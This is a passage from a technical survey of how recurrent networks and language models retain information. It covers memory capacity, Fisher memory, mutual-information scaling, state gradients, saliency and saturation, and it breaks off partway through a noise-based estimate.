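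$$I(x_{t-k};h_t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 - a^{2k}(1-a^2)\right).$$

The best decoder in this case is linear, unlike the one for coin tosses.

| Delay | Squared correlation, $a=0.9$ | Information, $a=0.9$ | Squared correlation, $a=0.99$ | Information, $a=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.190 | 0.152 bits | 0.0199 | 0.0145 bits |
| 10 | 0.0231 | 0.0169 bits | 0.0163 | 0.0118 bits |
| 50 | 0.000005 | 0.000004 bits | 0.0073 | 0.0053 bits |

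With $a = 0.9$ the squared correlation halves about every 3.3 steps, and with $a = 0.99$ about every 34. At delay 50 the slower network holds more than a thousand times as much information about the input. It pays for this at delay 0, where it holds less than a tenth as much. The squared correlations over all delays add up to

$$(1-a^2)(1 + a^2 + a^4 + \dots) = 1$$

whatever the value of $a$. Remembering for longer therefore means remembering each input less well.

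For a given delay $k$, the squared correlation is largest when $a^2 = k/(k+1)$, and its value is then roughly $1/(e(k+1))$. For delay 50 the best $a$ is 0.990, so the 0.7% in the table is the most a single linear unit can achieve at that delay.

### Linear memory capacity

The total of 1 is a special case of a theorem that Herbert Jaeger proved in the early 2000s. Jaeger was working on echo state networks, in which the recurrent weights are random and stay fixed, and only a linear readout learns. Tiňo and Rodan (2012), in *Short Term Memory Quantifications in Input-Driven Linear Dynamical Systems*, set out the definition. One feeds a noise-free network a stream of independent, identically distributed numbers. For each delay, one fits the best linear readout for reproducing the input from that many steps ago, and takes the squared correlation between its output and the true input. The sum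 over all delays is the memory capacity. Jaeger's theorem is that a network of $N$ units cannot have a capacity above $N$. (Some definitions start the sum at delay 1, which leaves out the current input.)

How a network distributes its capacity over the delays depends on its weights. If each of $N$ linear units passes its value to the next, the state contains the last $N$ inputs perfectly and nothing older. The one-unit network with $a = 0.99$ instead spreads a capacity of 1 over about a hundred delays.

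In theory, linear networks nearly always reach the maximum memory capacity. *Memory of recurrent networks* (2023) cites a proof that their capacity equals the rank of the matrix with columns $w, Uw, U^2w, \dots, U^{N-1}w$, where $w$ holds the input weights and $U$ the recurrent weights. This rank is $N$ for almost all random weights. Many published measurements differ from this value, a discrepancy the paper calls the "linear memory gap". The proof assumes exact arithmetic. After many multiplications by the same matrix, the contributions of neighbouring inputs often point in almost the same direction, and rounding easily destroys the small differences a readout needs to separate them.

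*Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks* (2020) extended the theory to non-linear networks and to inputs that depend on one another. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025), in *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks*, showed that changing only the size of the inputs can move the capacity of the same non-linear network to either end of its range, 1 or $N$. They used inputs of $+\sigma$ and $-\sigma$ in random order. If $\sigma$ is small, every unit responds almost linearly, and the network has the full capacity of a linear one, $N$. If $\sigma$ is large, each input drives all the units to their limits, so the state depends only on the sign of the current input and the capacity is 1.

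Ballarin and colleagues concluded that the measure has no practical value. That seems right for ranking architectures, since the ranking could change with the amplitude of the signal. The measure still describes a particular network with a particular input, but it counts only what a linear readout can recover. For example, the binary-digit state has a capacity of 1, although it contains its whole history. Similarly, *Context-dependent representation in recurrent neural networks* (2015) cites a result that linear networks can hold sparse inputs, which are mostly zero, for a time that grows exponentially with the number of units. This result relies on compressed sensing, which uses a nonlinear decoder that exploits the sparseness.

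### Fisher memory

Memory capacity treats the other inputs as the only obstacle. Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, considered noise inside the network instead. Their measure assumes linear units that each receive independent Gaussian noise of variance $\varepsilon$ at every step. Suppose that somebody slightly changes the input at delay $k$. The change shifts the probability distribution of the current state, and the Fisher information $J(k)$ expresses how easy the shift is to detect against the accumulated noise:

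$$J(k) = w^{\top}(U^{\top})^k\, C^{-1}\, U^k w$$

Here $U^k w$ is the effect of a unit change in the input on the state $k$ steps later, and $C$ is the covariance matrix of the noise in the state. The values of $J(k)$ over all delays $k$ form the Fisher memory curve.

In the one-unit network, the trace is $a^k$ and the noise variance is $\varepsilon/(1-a^2)$, so $J(k) = a^{2k}(1-a^2)/\varepsilon$. Apart from the factor $1/\varepsilon$, this is the squared correlation from the table. The two curves have the same shape because noise and competing inputs accumulate in the same way in a single unit.

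With more units, the memory capacity and the Fisher memory curve differ. Tiňo and Rodan proved that, under certain conditions on the weights, the memory capacity at every delay after 0 is larger than $\varepsilon J(k)$. They also recall that if the recurrent matrix has orthogonal eigenvectors, the input weights have length 1 and the noise has variance 1, the Fisher curve sums to 1 however many units there are, while the memory capacity sums to $N$, the number of units. Without noise, a readout can recover $N$ inputs from $N$ units, but noise hides the inputs that leave only a faint trace.

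A chain of units can do better. Each unit passes its value to the next, multiplied by a gain $g$, with noise of variance 1 at every unit. After $k$ steps the squared trace is $g^{2k}$, and the noise variance is $1 + g^2 + \dots + g^{2k}$. With a gain below 1, the total stays bounded. With a gain of 1, $J(k) = 1/(k+1)$, and the total grows like the logarithm of $N$. With a gain of 2, $J(k)$ stays above 3/4 at every step, so the total grows in proportion to $N$. Slides that Ganguli presented at KITP, a physics institute in Santa Barbara, give the same growth rates.

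A gain of 2 multiplies the signal by about a thousand in ten steps, but real units saturate. Ganguli and colleagues found that saturation limits the memory to the order of $\sqrt{N}$, which a network can reach by spreading the signal over more and more units as it travels. Obst and Boedecker (2013) add in *Guided Self-Organization of Input-Driven Recurrent Neural Networks* that in non-linear networks the Fisher curve also depends on the input and is hard to analyse. Even for linear networks, the curve leaves out interference from other inputs, because it treats all of them except the changed one as known. A working language model has both noise or rounding and interference from thousands of competing words.

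### Information between distant items in generated sequences

Shen (2019), in *Mutual Information Scaling and Expressive Power of Sequence Models*, measured forgetting from the sequences a network generates rather than from its hidden state. At each step, the network outputs a probability distribution, samples an item from it, and takes that item as its next input. The measure is how much information two items $t$ steps apart share.

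The information that two generated items share can differ greatly from the information that a state holds about an input, as the one-unit network shows. Suppose its successive states are the generated sequence and its inputs are the random part of each sample. With $a = 0.99$, two generated items 50 steps apart have a squared correlation of $0.99^{100}$, or 0.37, and share 0.33 bits. The current item shares only 0.0053 bits with the random number that entered 50 steps ago. The older item predicts the current one far better than any one input does because it already summarizes everything that came before it.

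A generated item depends on earlier ones only through the state, so by the data processing inequality it cannot share more information with an old item than the state does. It can share much less if the network stores the old item but doesn't use it to generate the new one. A fall in Shen's quantity therefore doesn't prove that the state has lost information.

Shen's theorem concerns a linear network whose output $o_t$ is the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance, from which the next item is drawn:

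$$h_t = U h_{t-1} + W x_{t-1}, \qquad o_t = V h_{t-1}, \qquad x_t = o_t + \text{noise}$$

Substituting the first equation into itself turns $o_t$ into a weighted sum of earlier items, with weights that contain powers of $U$. The covariance between $x_t$ and $x_0$ is then a fixed linear combination of the covariances at earlier steps. Shen solved this recurrence with a generating function, a power series whose coefficients are the covariances. Because this function is a ratio of polynomials, Shen concluded that the covariances either grow or shrink exponentially. Shen set aside the case where they grow, in which the network merely repeats its starting condition. When they shrink, the fresh noise in every item keeps the variance of $x_t$ away from zero, so the correlation shrinks exponentially too. For small correlations the mutual information is about half the squared correlation, so it also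 shrinks exponentially.

The theorem does not cover gates or tanh, so Shen tested those experimentally. The training data were 10,000 binary sequences of length 512, built so that the information between symbols at distance $\tau$ was $0.1\,\tau^{-0.4}$ nats, which roughly halves from distance 100 to distance 500. In sequences generated by simple recurrent networks, the information fell exponentially, as $e^{-\tau/\xi}$, and widening the networks raised the length $\xi$ only to about 100. At that value, the information falls by a factor of about 55 from distance 100 to distance 500. A single-layer Transformer of width 16 reproduced the power law well.

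The results for LSTMs are less clear than Shen's summary implies by grouping them with the simple networks. The exponential fall was clear only in very small LSTMs. For LSTMs with more than 8 units, Shen found the curve hard to distinguish from a power law over the distances measured.

On Wikipedia text, character-level LSTMs did not reproduce the slow decay at long distances, while the largest word-level LSTM, with 2,048 units, showed a power law up to about 150 characters. Word-level Transformers with three and five layers showed a slowly falling tail up to about 500 characters, as did GPT-2, which was trained on a different and much larger body of text. But Shen cut off the training signal for LSTMs after 100 characters or 50 tokens and gave the Transformers 512 characters or 128 tokens, which may explain part of the gap. Shen also found that the validation text, used to choose the best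 model, lacked the long-distance power law of the training text, and advised caution with the word-level results.

### A limit set by the size of the stored history

The mutual information between two single items is a poor measure of how much a model has to store. *L2M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that repeats one random word from a vocabulary of $M$. Any two positions share $\log M$ of information however far apart they are, more than in any natural language, yet a model needs to remember only one word. The paper therefore measures the information between the first part of a text and all the rest, which it calls bipartite mutual information.

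Their theorem limits how much bipartite information a model can reproduce. Let $X$ be the first half of a text of length $L$ and $Y$ the second half as generated by the model. The history state $z$ is the smallest set of stored numbers that, together with the current token, determines the model's predictions. In a recurrent network this is the recurrent state, and in a Transformer it is the stored entries for all earlier tokens.

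1. $Y$ depends on $X$ only through $z$ and the current token $x$. By the data processing inequality, $I(X;Y) \leq I(z,x;Y)$.
2. No variable can share more information than its own entropy, so $I(z,x;Y) \leq H(z,x)$.
3. The entropy of a pair is at most the sum of the separate entropies, $H(z) + H(x)$.
4. If each stored number can carry at most $C$ of information, then $H(z) \leq C\dim(z)$, and a token from a vocabulary of $M$ adds at most $\log M$.

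Together these give

$$I(X;Y) \leq C\dim(z) + \log M.$$

The fourth step fails for numbers of unlimited precision, as the binary-digit state shows. Chen and colleagues offer two other ways to complete the proof. One assumes that networks store separate facts in nearly perpendicular directions. The number of such directions in a space of dimension $d$ grows at most exponentially with $d$. The other assumes that the state stays within a bounded region and that small changes to the state have small effects on the predictions. Either assumption again makes differences beyond some decimal place useless.

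Chen and colleagues estimated how much information the two halves of real texts share, using the probabilities that a large language model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, assigned to books and Wikipedia articles. The shared information grew as a power of the text's length over thousands of tokens. For texts split into unequal parts, the exponents were between about 0.6 and 0.8. The estimates depend on how well LLaMA predicts distant text, and Chen and colleagues think the true exponents are higher.

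If the growth continues, a model needs a history state that grows at least as fast. A Transformer's history state grows in proportion to the text, which is more than enough. Hybrids of Mamba and full attention layers meet the requirement for the same reason. A purely recurrent model of fixed size will fall short at some length unless developers enlarge it as the texts get longer. Meeting the requirement doesn't guarantee good predictions, because it concerns only storage.

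Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2-style Transformers and Mamba models on artificial Gaussian sequences for which they knew the correct probabilities. The Transformers' error stayed steady up to 4,096 tokens, while that of the smaller Mamba models rose with length. On books, too, Mamba did worse relative to Transformers at later positions. A Transformer with 125 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million predicted equally well at the start of a passage, but the Transformer did better later on. A Mamba model with 790 million parameters began ahead of a Transformer with 355 million, but lost that lead later. Chen and colleagues warn against calling Mamba the worse architecture, because its computation grows only linearly with length and a larger Mamba model may still need less of it than a Transformer.

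### How many bits prediction and generation need

*Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation* (Feng and Meng, 2026) addresses how small a state can be when the source is simple, which the bound on storage leaves open. It answers this for hidden Markov sources, in which an unseen regime switches at random and each regime emits symbols with its own probabilities. In the main example, an alarm is sounding or silent at each step. It sounds 10% of the time in one regime and 90% of the time in the other, and the regime persists from one step to the next with probability 4/5. An observer who knows these probabilities should keep a belief, which is the probability of each regime given the alarms and silences so far, but a finite state can store this belief only in rounded form.

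For answering questions about the future, such as whether an alarm will sound in the next hundred steps, rounding does little harm. Each update shrinks the existing error by a factor $\kappa$ below 1 before rounding adds at most $\eta$:

$$\text{error}_{t+1} \leq \kappa\,\text{error}_t + \eta$$

The error therefore never exceeds $\eta/(1-\kappa)$. The state needs on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits to keep every answer's error in log probability within $\varepsilon$, however far ahead the question extends. Rapid forgetting helps here because old rounding errors fade along with old inputs.

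Generating the future takes more memory. A state with $K$ possible values can give at most $K$ next-symbol distributions, so the model has to approximate for most steps. These errors add up over a continuation of $T$ symbols. To keep the total below $\varepsilon$, each approximation has to become finer as $T$ grows. Feng and Meng proved that the memory required for sources with two regimes is of order $\log(T/\varepsilon)$ bits. In the alarm example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, their construction answers all questions with 5 bits. With the same tolerance on the log probability of every possible continuation, it needs 9 bits to generate 100 symbols and 12 bits to generate 10,000.

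The dependence on $T$ disappears if the model can keep private randomness, because it can then draw a regime from its belief once and simulate the source from there. This takes 5 bits in the example. The dependence also disappears if the allowed error is a fixed amount per symbol, as when researchers compare language models by average loss. The extra bits are therefore needed when the generator's state depends only on the visible symbols and its total error must stay small.

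Feng and Meng's general lower bound covers any source, including a language model that a smaller recurrent model learns to imitate. For a student with $K$ states, the total error (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions over continuations) is at least

$$2\sum_{j=0}^{T-1} D_K(j),$$

where $D_K(j)$ is the smallest mean squared distance between the teacher's next-token distributions at step $j$ and the nearest of $K$ fixed ones. Nobody knows yet how quickly $D_K$ falls with $K$ for real language models, so the bound gives no definite number of bits for them.

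Some sources require much more memory. Suppose each bit is a noisy copy of the bit $n$ steps earlier, and the model has to track how many of the last $n$ bits were 1. For $n = 512$, storing the count takes 10 bits, but keeping it exact requires storing all 512 input bits, because each update depends on the value of the bit leaving the window. If a root-mean-square error of about 2.5 is acceptable, 47 bits are enough. In general, a mean squared error of $E^2$, well below the count's variance, requires on the order of $n/(1+E^2) + \log n$ bits.

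### Can recurrent models represent long-range structure?

A recurrent state of fixed size can hold at least some information indefinitely. Take one tanh unit with a recurrent weight of 2, so that $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$. Without input, the state settles at either +0.96 or −0.96. An input of +3 moves it to the positive side, and after that no sequence of inputs smaller than 0.53 in size can move it back. The unit therefore holds one bit indefinitely, even if the state is rounded to one decimal place. Shen's proof doesn't cover this case because it is about linear units, which cannot have two resting points.

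A state of $b$ bits can carry up to $b$ bits over any distance, but Chen and colleagues' bound establishes that it cannot carry an amount that keeps growing with the text. The conclusion holds for every recurrent model of fixed size and finite precision, provided that the information shared by the two halves of a text grows without limit. Measurements support such growth for thousands of tokens, and beyond that range it is an extrapolation.

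The bound also does not give the length at which a fixed-size state becomes too small. One of the curves that Chen and colleagues fitted, for an unequal split, is $2.01\,L^{0.79}$ nats, or about 2,070 bits at 4,096 tokens. It reaches 6,400 bits, the capacity of a state of 200 32-bit numbers, only at about 17,000 tokens. The Mamba models tested have far larger states than that, yet the smaller ones were already behind on books within 4,096 tokens. A shortage of bits is therefore an unlikely explanation. More probably, the update rule and the training left much of the state's capacity unused, or filled it with information that later layers could not read.

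Even when forgetting is exponential, its rate matters more than its form. A network with some units at $a = 0.9$, others at 0.99 and others at 0.999 can approximate a power law over several hundred steps, and the exponential decay becomes visible only after that. A Transformer with a limited window has a similar boundary, since it cannot directly access anything older than the window.

Feng and Meng's results imply that a small recurrent state is enough for hidden Markov sources, where the dependence between symbols fades exponentially. For the noisy copies, any model, recurrent or not, needs memory in proportion to the distance. Natural language probably lies between these cases, so how much a given LSTM or Mamba model retains has to be measured. One common measure, the derivative of the state with respect to an earlier input, can mislead. Once the tanh unit's state has settled, its derivative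 with respect to the input that set it shrinks about sixfold at every step, although the stored bit never fades.

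## Gradients of the state with respect to earlier embeddings

Derivatives are still attractive because they require neither a trained decoder nor labelled data. The derivative is a single number in a one-unit network but a matrix in an LSTM, where both the state and the embedding have many components.

### Averaging and decomposing the matrix

Verwimp and colleagues used LSTM language models with 64-component embeddings and one layer of 256 cells. For every position $t$ in a text and every delay $k$, they computed the derivative of each component of the cell state with respect to each component of the embedding $k$ steps earlier:

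$$G_{t,k} = \frac{\partial c_t}{\partial e_{t-k}}$$

This state gradient has 256 rows, one for each component of the cell state, and 64 columns, one for each component of the embedding. Multiplying it by a small change in the embedding of "cat" gives the approximate change in the cell state at "mat". (The 2018 paper gives the dimensions the other way round, but multiplies the matrix in this order.)

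The calculation uses the chain rule, as training does. For a simple recurrent network, the result is a long product:

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial e_{t-k}} = \Lambda_t U\,\Lambda_{t-1} U \cdots \Lambda_{t-k+1} U\,\Lambda_{t-k} W$$

Here $\Lambda_i$ is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of $g$ at step $i$, which for tanh lie between 0 and 1. Each extra step of delay multiplies the derivative by $U$ and another slope matrix. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) used this product to show that the derivative shrinks exponentially with delay if the recurrent weights are small enough. In an LSTM, the chain rule has to be applied to both the cell state and the hidden state through every gate.

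Verwimp and colleagues then averaged the matrices over all positions in a corpus and applied singular value decomposition to the average:

$$\bar{G}_k = \sigma_1 p_1 q_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 p_2 q_2^{\top} + \dots + \sigma_{64}\, p_{64}\, q_{64}^{\top}$$

The vectors $q_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in embedding space, and the $p_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of cell states. The singular values $\sigma_i$, which are unrelated to the gate function $\sigma$, run from largest to smallest. On average, a small change of length $\delta$ along $q_i$ moves the cell state $k$ steps later by $\sigma_i\delta$ along $p_i$. The network therefore carries over best the directions with large singular values, and we can find these directions without guessing in advance what they mean.

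To follow a known property, such as singular against plural, Verwimp and colleagues subtracted the average embedding of plural nouns from that of singular nouns and scaled the difference to length 1. If $d$ is the resulting vector, its relative memory is

$$m = \frac{\lVert \bar{G}_k d \rVert}{\sigma_1}.$$

Relative memory, $m$, is 1 if no direction has a larger effect on the state than $d$, and 0 if $d$ has no average effect. If the only singular values are 2 and 0.5, and $d = 0.6\,q_1 + 0.8\,q_2$, a unit step along $d$ moves the state by 1.2 along $p_1$ and 0.4 along $p_2$. The total distance is about 1.26, so $m$ is 0.63. Relative memory only compares directions at the same delay, so $m$ would stay the same if every singular value fell by a factor of 100 from one delay to another.

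### Results on newspaper text

Verwimp and colleagues trained the models on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of newspaper text, and calculated the gradients on its validation set. In the model that learned its embeddings together with its other weights, the singular values fell sharply within about five words, but a small effect remained after more than 20.

The largest singular value fell more slowly than the others. At delay 29 it made up 16% of the sum, compared with 1.6% if all 64 were equal. Verwimp and colleagues conclude that the memory becomes more selective with delay. At least seven directions still affect the state, because none can contribute more than 16% of the sum. In a second model, which used fixed embeddings pretrained on 110 million words, the largest singular value made up 50% of the sum at delay 29.

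Pronouns had the largest effect on the cell state at delay 0, with a top singular value of 1.95, compared with 1.66 for nouns, 1.65 for verbs, and 1.44 for adverbs. The difference between singular and plural nouns had slightly higher relative memory than the difference between common and proper nouns at delay 0, but lower relative memory at every later delay.

Verwimp and colleagues also measured the cosine between each property and the space spanned by the five best directions. In the second model it was around 0.4 at delays above 10, which is above chance, since a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.28 with that space. They considered 0.4 low because the top five singular values made up 60% to 80% of the sum. They took this to mean that the five directions covered 60% to 80% of the embedding space, but five directions span only 5 of its 64 dimensions, whatever their singular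 values.

### Changing the scale of the embeddings

Doubling all the embeddings and halving the matrices that multiply them leaves every state of the network unchanged but halves every state gradient. The size of a singular value therefore depends partly on the arbitrary scale of the embeddings. *State Gradients for Analyzing Memory in LSTM Language Models*, a longer follow-up by Verwimp, Van hamme and Wambacq, corrects for this by writing the covariance matrix of the embeddings as $LL^{\top}$ and replacing $\bar{G}_k$ with $\bar{G}_k L$. A unit step in any direction then corresponds to one standard deviation of the vocabulary's embeddings in that direction, and the doubling no longer changes the singular values.

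Before normalisation, the top singular value at delay 0 was 2.66 for the model with jointly trained embeddings and 0.55 for the one with pre-trained embeddings, but the model with pre-trained embeddings had the larger value once they were normalised.

The follow-up did not reproduce two of the 2018 findings. Nouns and verbs now had the largest effects, and pronouns had smaller effects than adjectives and adverbs. The model with pre-trained embeddings now had the longer and less selective memory. Besides normalising, Verwimp and colleagues had trained on sequences of 200 words instead of 50 and fixed a preprocessing error that ended every sentence twice, so the cause of each reversal is uncertain. As in 2018, the effects narrowed to fewer directions as the delay grew, and after more than 40 words nearly all of the remaining average effect lay in about five directions.

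Among the properties of nouns, the difference between singular and plural now had the lowest relative memory. This average covers all nouns, including many objects whose number no later verb depends on, so the model may still retain the plural of "flights" until it reaches "were".

### Training and cell types

The follow-up compared the trained LSTM with one with random weights. The random network's top singular value fell exponentially with delay. Training slowed this decay and made the memory more selective, so the long tail is learned.

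To compare cell types, Verwimp and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which has gates but only one state vector. The top singular value was largest for the LSTM's cell state, followed by the GRU's state and the LSTM's hidden state. This order is weak evidence about memory, because the normalisation covers the embeddings but not the states, and a cell state can hold much larger numbers than the other two, which stay between −1 and 1. Such differences in scale also make raw gradients hard to compare across layers. The narrowing is less sensitive to scale, and it was slower in the GRU than in the LSTM.

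In the simple network, the top singular value was below $10^{-10}$ after 20 words. But this network had hardly learned the task. Its perplexity, roughly the number of words it was choosing among, was 648, compared with 104 for the LSTM.

To check the method, Verwimp and colleagues also built an artificial task in which they knew how long the LSTM needed each input. In each cycle, a random letter appears once, followed by 15 copies of the previous cycle's random letter. For example, D and fifteen Cs are followed by E and fifteen Ds. The network needs the single D to predict the first copy, 17 steps later, and no longer needs it once the copies end. The LSTM made only 15 avoidable errors in about 161,000 predictions.

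A linear classifier could identify the single letter from the cell state until the copies ended, but did barely better than chance afterwards. The singular values also dropped to a low level at that point, so both measures showed the letter being lost at the same time. Before then, the classifier's accuracy stayed high while the singular values fell and then rose again as the moment to predict the letter approached. The singular values reflected how strongly the letter affected the state, which is different from how much information about the letter the state contained.

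### Effects that cancel in the average

Consider a state with two components, $(x_1x_2,\ x_2)$, where each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Multiplying the components recovers $x_1$, so the state retains the first input completely. Its derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $(1, 0)$ when $x_2$ is +1 and $(-1, 0)$ when $x_2$ is −1. Averaged over inputs, this derivative is the zero vector, so its only singular value is zero.

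Many words can push the state in opposite directions depending on context, so averaging gradients over texts can hide their influence. If a component of the state tracks whether a review is favourable, strengthening "not" should lower that component in "not good" and raise it in "not bad". Averaging the gradients over both phrases could make "not" appear to have no effect. The top singular value of an average of matrices can't exceed the average of their top singular values, and it may be far smaller.

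This complicates one of the follow-up's clearest results, that rare words have larger and longer-lasting effects than frequent ones. Verwimp and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the top singular value for individual words. By that fit, the effect of "the" halves about every word, and the effect of "congressional" about every six words. They attribute such differences to rare words usually carrying more meaning. But the average for "the" covers far more occurrences, in far more varied contexts, so more can cancel out.

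The problem may be worst at long delays, because more words come between the input and the state, and any of them can change the sign of the input's effect. The narrowing to five directions could mean that the network keeps only a few kinds of information, or that only a few kinds affect the state in the same way regardless of which words follow.

The remedy is to average the squares. For any direction $d$,

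$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert G_{t,k}\,d \rVert^2 = d^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}\left[G_{t,k}^{\top}G_{t,k}\right] d,$$

and the eigenvectors of the matrix in the middle are the embedding directions with the largest typical effect, whatever its sign. In the two-component example, the root-mean-square effect of $x_1$ is 1. Comparing this matrix with $\bar{G}_k$ would show how much the signed average had hidden.

### Vanishing saliency

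Researchers who want to explain a classifier's decision often differentiate its output instead of its state. The saliency of an input feature is the absolute value of the derivative of the output score with respect to that feature. By the chain rule, this derivative passes through the state, so an early input that barely affects the final state also has almost no saliency, unless the output also depends directly on earlier states.

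Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, argued that this makes saliency unreliable for LSTMs. They expanded the derivative of one hidden state with respect to the previous one and dropped the terms containing recurrent weight matrices, which vanish over many steps if those matrices are small enough. What remains is

$$o_t \odot (1-\tanh^2(c_t)) \odot f_t$$

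for every step, so saliency should fade as the forget gates multiply.

Ismail and colleagues' derivation overstates how quickly the gradient shrinks. The cell state passes directly to the next cell state, so the forget gate applies at every step, but the output gate and the tanh slope apply only once, when the final hidden state is read out. With a forget gate of 0.95, an output gate of 0.5 and a tanh slope of 0.6, their formula multiplies the gradient by 0.007 over four steps, while the direct path multiplies it by 0.24. If the forget gates are very close to 1, the gradient along this path can last for hundreds of steps.

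Their experiments are more persuasive. Each artificial example was a grid of random noise with 100 features and 100 time steps. In a box covering some of the features and time steps, they added 1 to every value for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. An ideal saliency map would highlight the box. The table gives each network's accuracy, followed by a score for the overlap between its saliency map and the input.

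| Network | Early box | Middle box | Late box |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.019 |
| LSTM with max pooling | 99.9%, 0.002 | 100%, 0.001 | 100%, 0.002 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, 0.103 | 100%, 0.124 | 100%, 0.110 |

The early box cannot test saliency in the plain LSTM, because a network that is right 53% of the time on two classes has not learned to use the box. The middle box is a better test. The LSTM classified almost every example correctly, so it must have used the box, yet the saliency map did not highlight it. A low score may also have causes other than distance from the output. Max pooling takes the highest value of each hidden unit over all time steps, which gives the output direct access to early states, but its overlap was also close to zero.

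A test on brain scans supports this. The network had to identify which task a person was performing from a recording that ended with a period of rest. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance. Yet more than 70% of the features in the top tenth of the LSTM's saliency map came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the features that the input-cell attention network ranked highest lowered it by 6%. The LSTM was therefore using information that its own gradients ranked too low.

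In input-cell attention, an attention module computes several weighted averages of all the inputs so far at each step, and the LSTM cell receives these instead of the current input alone. This gives the gradient a short path from the last step to every input. But the modified network has to store all its inputs, so its saliency map can't be used to measure what the original LSTM retained in its fixed-size state.

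*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) later reduced vanishing saliency without changing the architecture. Its method masks the features with the smallest gradients during training and penalises the network if its output changes. Vanishing saliency therefore depends on the trained weights as well as on the recurrent design.

### A stored bit with almost no gradient

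Saturation can give an accurate network near-zero gradients. For example, the tanh unit that stores one bit settles at +0.96 or −0.96, and an input of 3 moves it from the negative value to the positive one. Ten steps later, the derivative of its state with respect to that input is about $10^{-8}$. If the input had been 0, the state would still be −0.96, a difference of 1.9. The derivative is near zero because it measures only the effect of tiny changes to the input, and a slightly different large input would have stored the same bit.

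This kind of memory works because small differences die out. *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies* (El Hihi and Bengio) restates an earlier result that a network which stores information reliably near a stable resting point must have step-to-step derivatives below 1 in size, so their product goes to zero. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (Park, Ságodi and Sokół, 2023) makes the same point about networks with any number of stable resting points. Such a network can indefinitely store which point it settled at, but the gradient that would help it learn what to store disappears.

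Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients*, explain when a vanishing gradient means forgetting. If the update brings every pair of states closer together, all states converge and the past is lost. If there are two resting points, the update brings states together near each point but keeps the two groups apart. Measuring the gradient near one of the points doesn't show which case applies.

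Saturation also occurs in LSTMs trained on text. Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020), in *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*, trained a one-layer LSTM language model on the raw text of the Penn Treebank. Its forget gates were mostly close to 0 or 1, and the amounts it added to the cell state were mostly close to −1, 0 or 1. With such saturation, the gradient with respect to a word's embedding can be tiny even at delay 0, although the cell state stores the word. For example, if the input to the candidate's tanh is 3, the candidate is 0.995, but the slope there is only 0.01. If the input and forget gates are near 1, the cell state keeps almost all of the candidate's value, but its derivative with respect to the embedding is tiny. Low singular values in Verwimp and colleagues' networks could partly reflect words stored this way, although their networks were smaller than this one.

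Derivatives can recover what they miss at a single point if one adds them up between two inputs. Let $c(e)$ be the final state as a function of one earlier embedding, with all other words fixed, and let $G(e)$ be its derivative. For any two embeddings $e$ and $e'$,

$$c(e') - c(e) = \left[\int_0^1 G\big(e + u(e'-e)\big)\,du\right](e'-e).$$

In the tanh unit, the derivative is negligible at inputs of 0 and 3. The threshold that decides which side the state settles on is at about 1.915, where the derivative after ten steps is 1,024. Integrating the derivative from 0 to 3 gives the full difference of 1.9 in the state. A few inputs near such a threshold can dominate an average of squared gradients, so the average alone may overstate or understate how much the state depends on the input.

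### Gradients in state space models

State space models avoid part of this difficulty because, if the coefficients of the update stay fixed, the state is a weighted sum of the inputs, and its derivative with respect to an input is the same however much that input changes. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* that the derivative of a layer's output with respect to an earlier input shrinks at least exponentially with distance when every factor multiplying the old state is below a limit smaller than 1. They also found an exponential fall in Mamba models of several sizes, both before and during training.

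The theorem doesn't determine how fast the decay is. If the largest factor is 0.999, its product over 1,000 steps is still 0.37. According to *Sessa* (2026), Mamba can slow the decay by keeping its update close to zero over a long stretch, which almost freezes the state. The exponential decay returns once the model can't keep the update that small.

Even in Mamba, a small derivative doesn't guarantee that a large change to a token would have little effect, because the coefficients depend on the input, so changing a token can also change how much of the earlier state survives. Wang and colleagues tested larger changes by feeding 1,024-pixel images to a classifier one pixel at a time and replacing some of the pixels with noise. Noise in the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, while noise in the first 32 only cut it to 65.8%. A Transformer lost more from noise at the beginning,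 which cut its accuracy from 58.0% to 44.7%, than from noise at the end, which cut it to 53.5%.

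## How much noise an embedding can take before the state changes

The Mamba experiment added noise to the first or last pixels of an image to measure how much a classifier's accuracy depends on them. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, instead add Gaussian noise to every word embedding in a sentence and search for the largest amounts that leave a chosen hidden state nearly unchanged. In their illustration, "It is very funny!", they can add a lot of noise to "It". Many other vectors would therefore have given almost the same state, so they infer that the network has discarded most of the information about the word. The state still depends closely on "funny", since they can add only a little noise to it.

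### From conditional entropy to noise

The derivation starts from the mutual information between sentences and states, $H(X) - H(X|S)$. For a given model and corpus, $H(X)$ is the same for every layer, so only the conditional entropy $H(X|S)$ needs to be estimated. Guan and colleagues take one state $s$ at a time and ask how uncertain the sentence is when only $s$ is known. An exact answer requires the probability of every possible sentence given $s$, which is infeasible to compute for a deep network, so they make three approximations.

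They treat the words as independent, which lets them split the uncertainty about the sentence into a sum over its words:

$$H(X|s) = \sum_i H(X_i|s)$$

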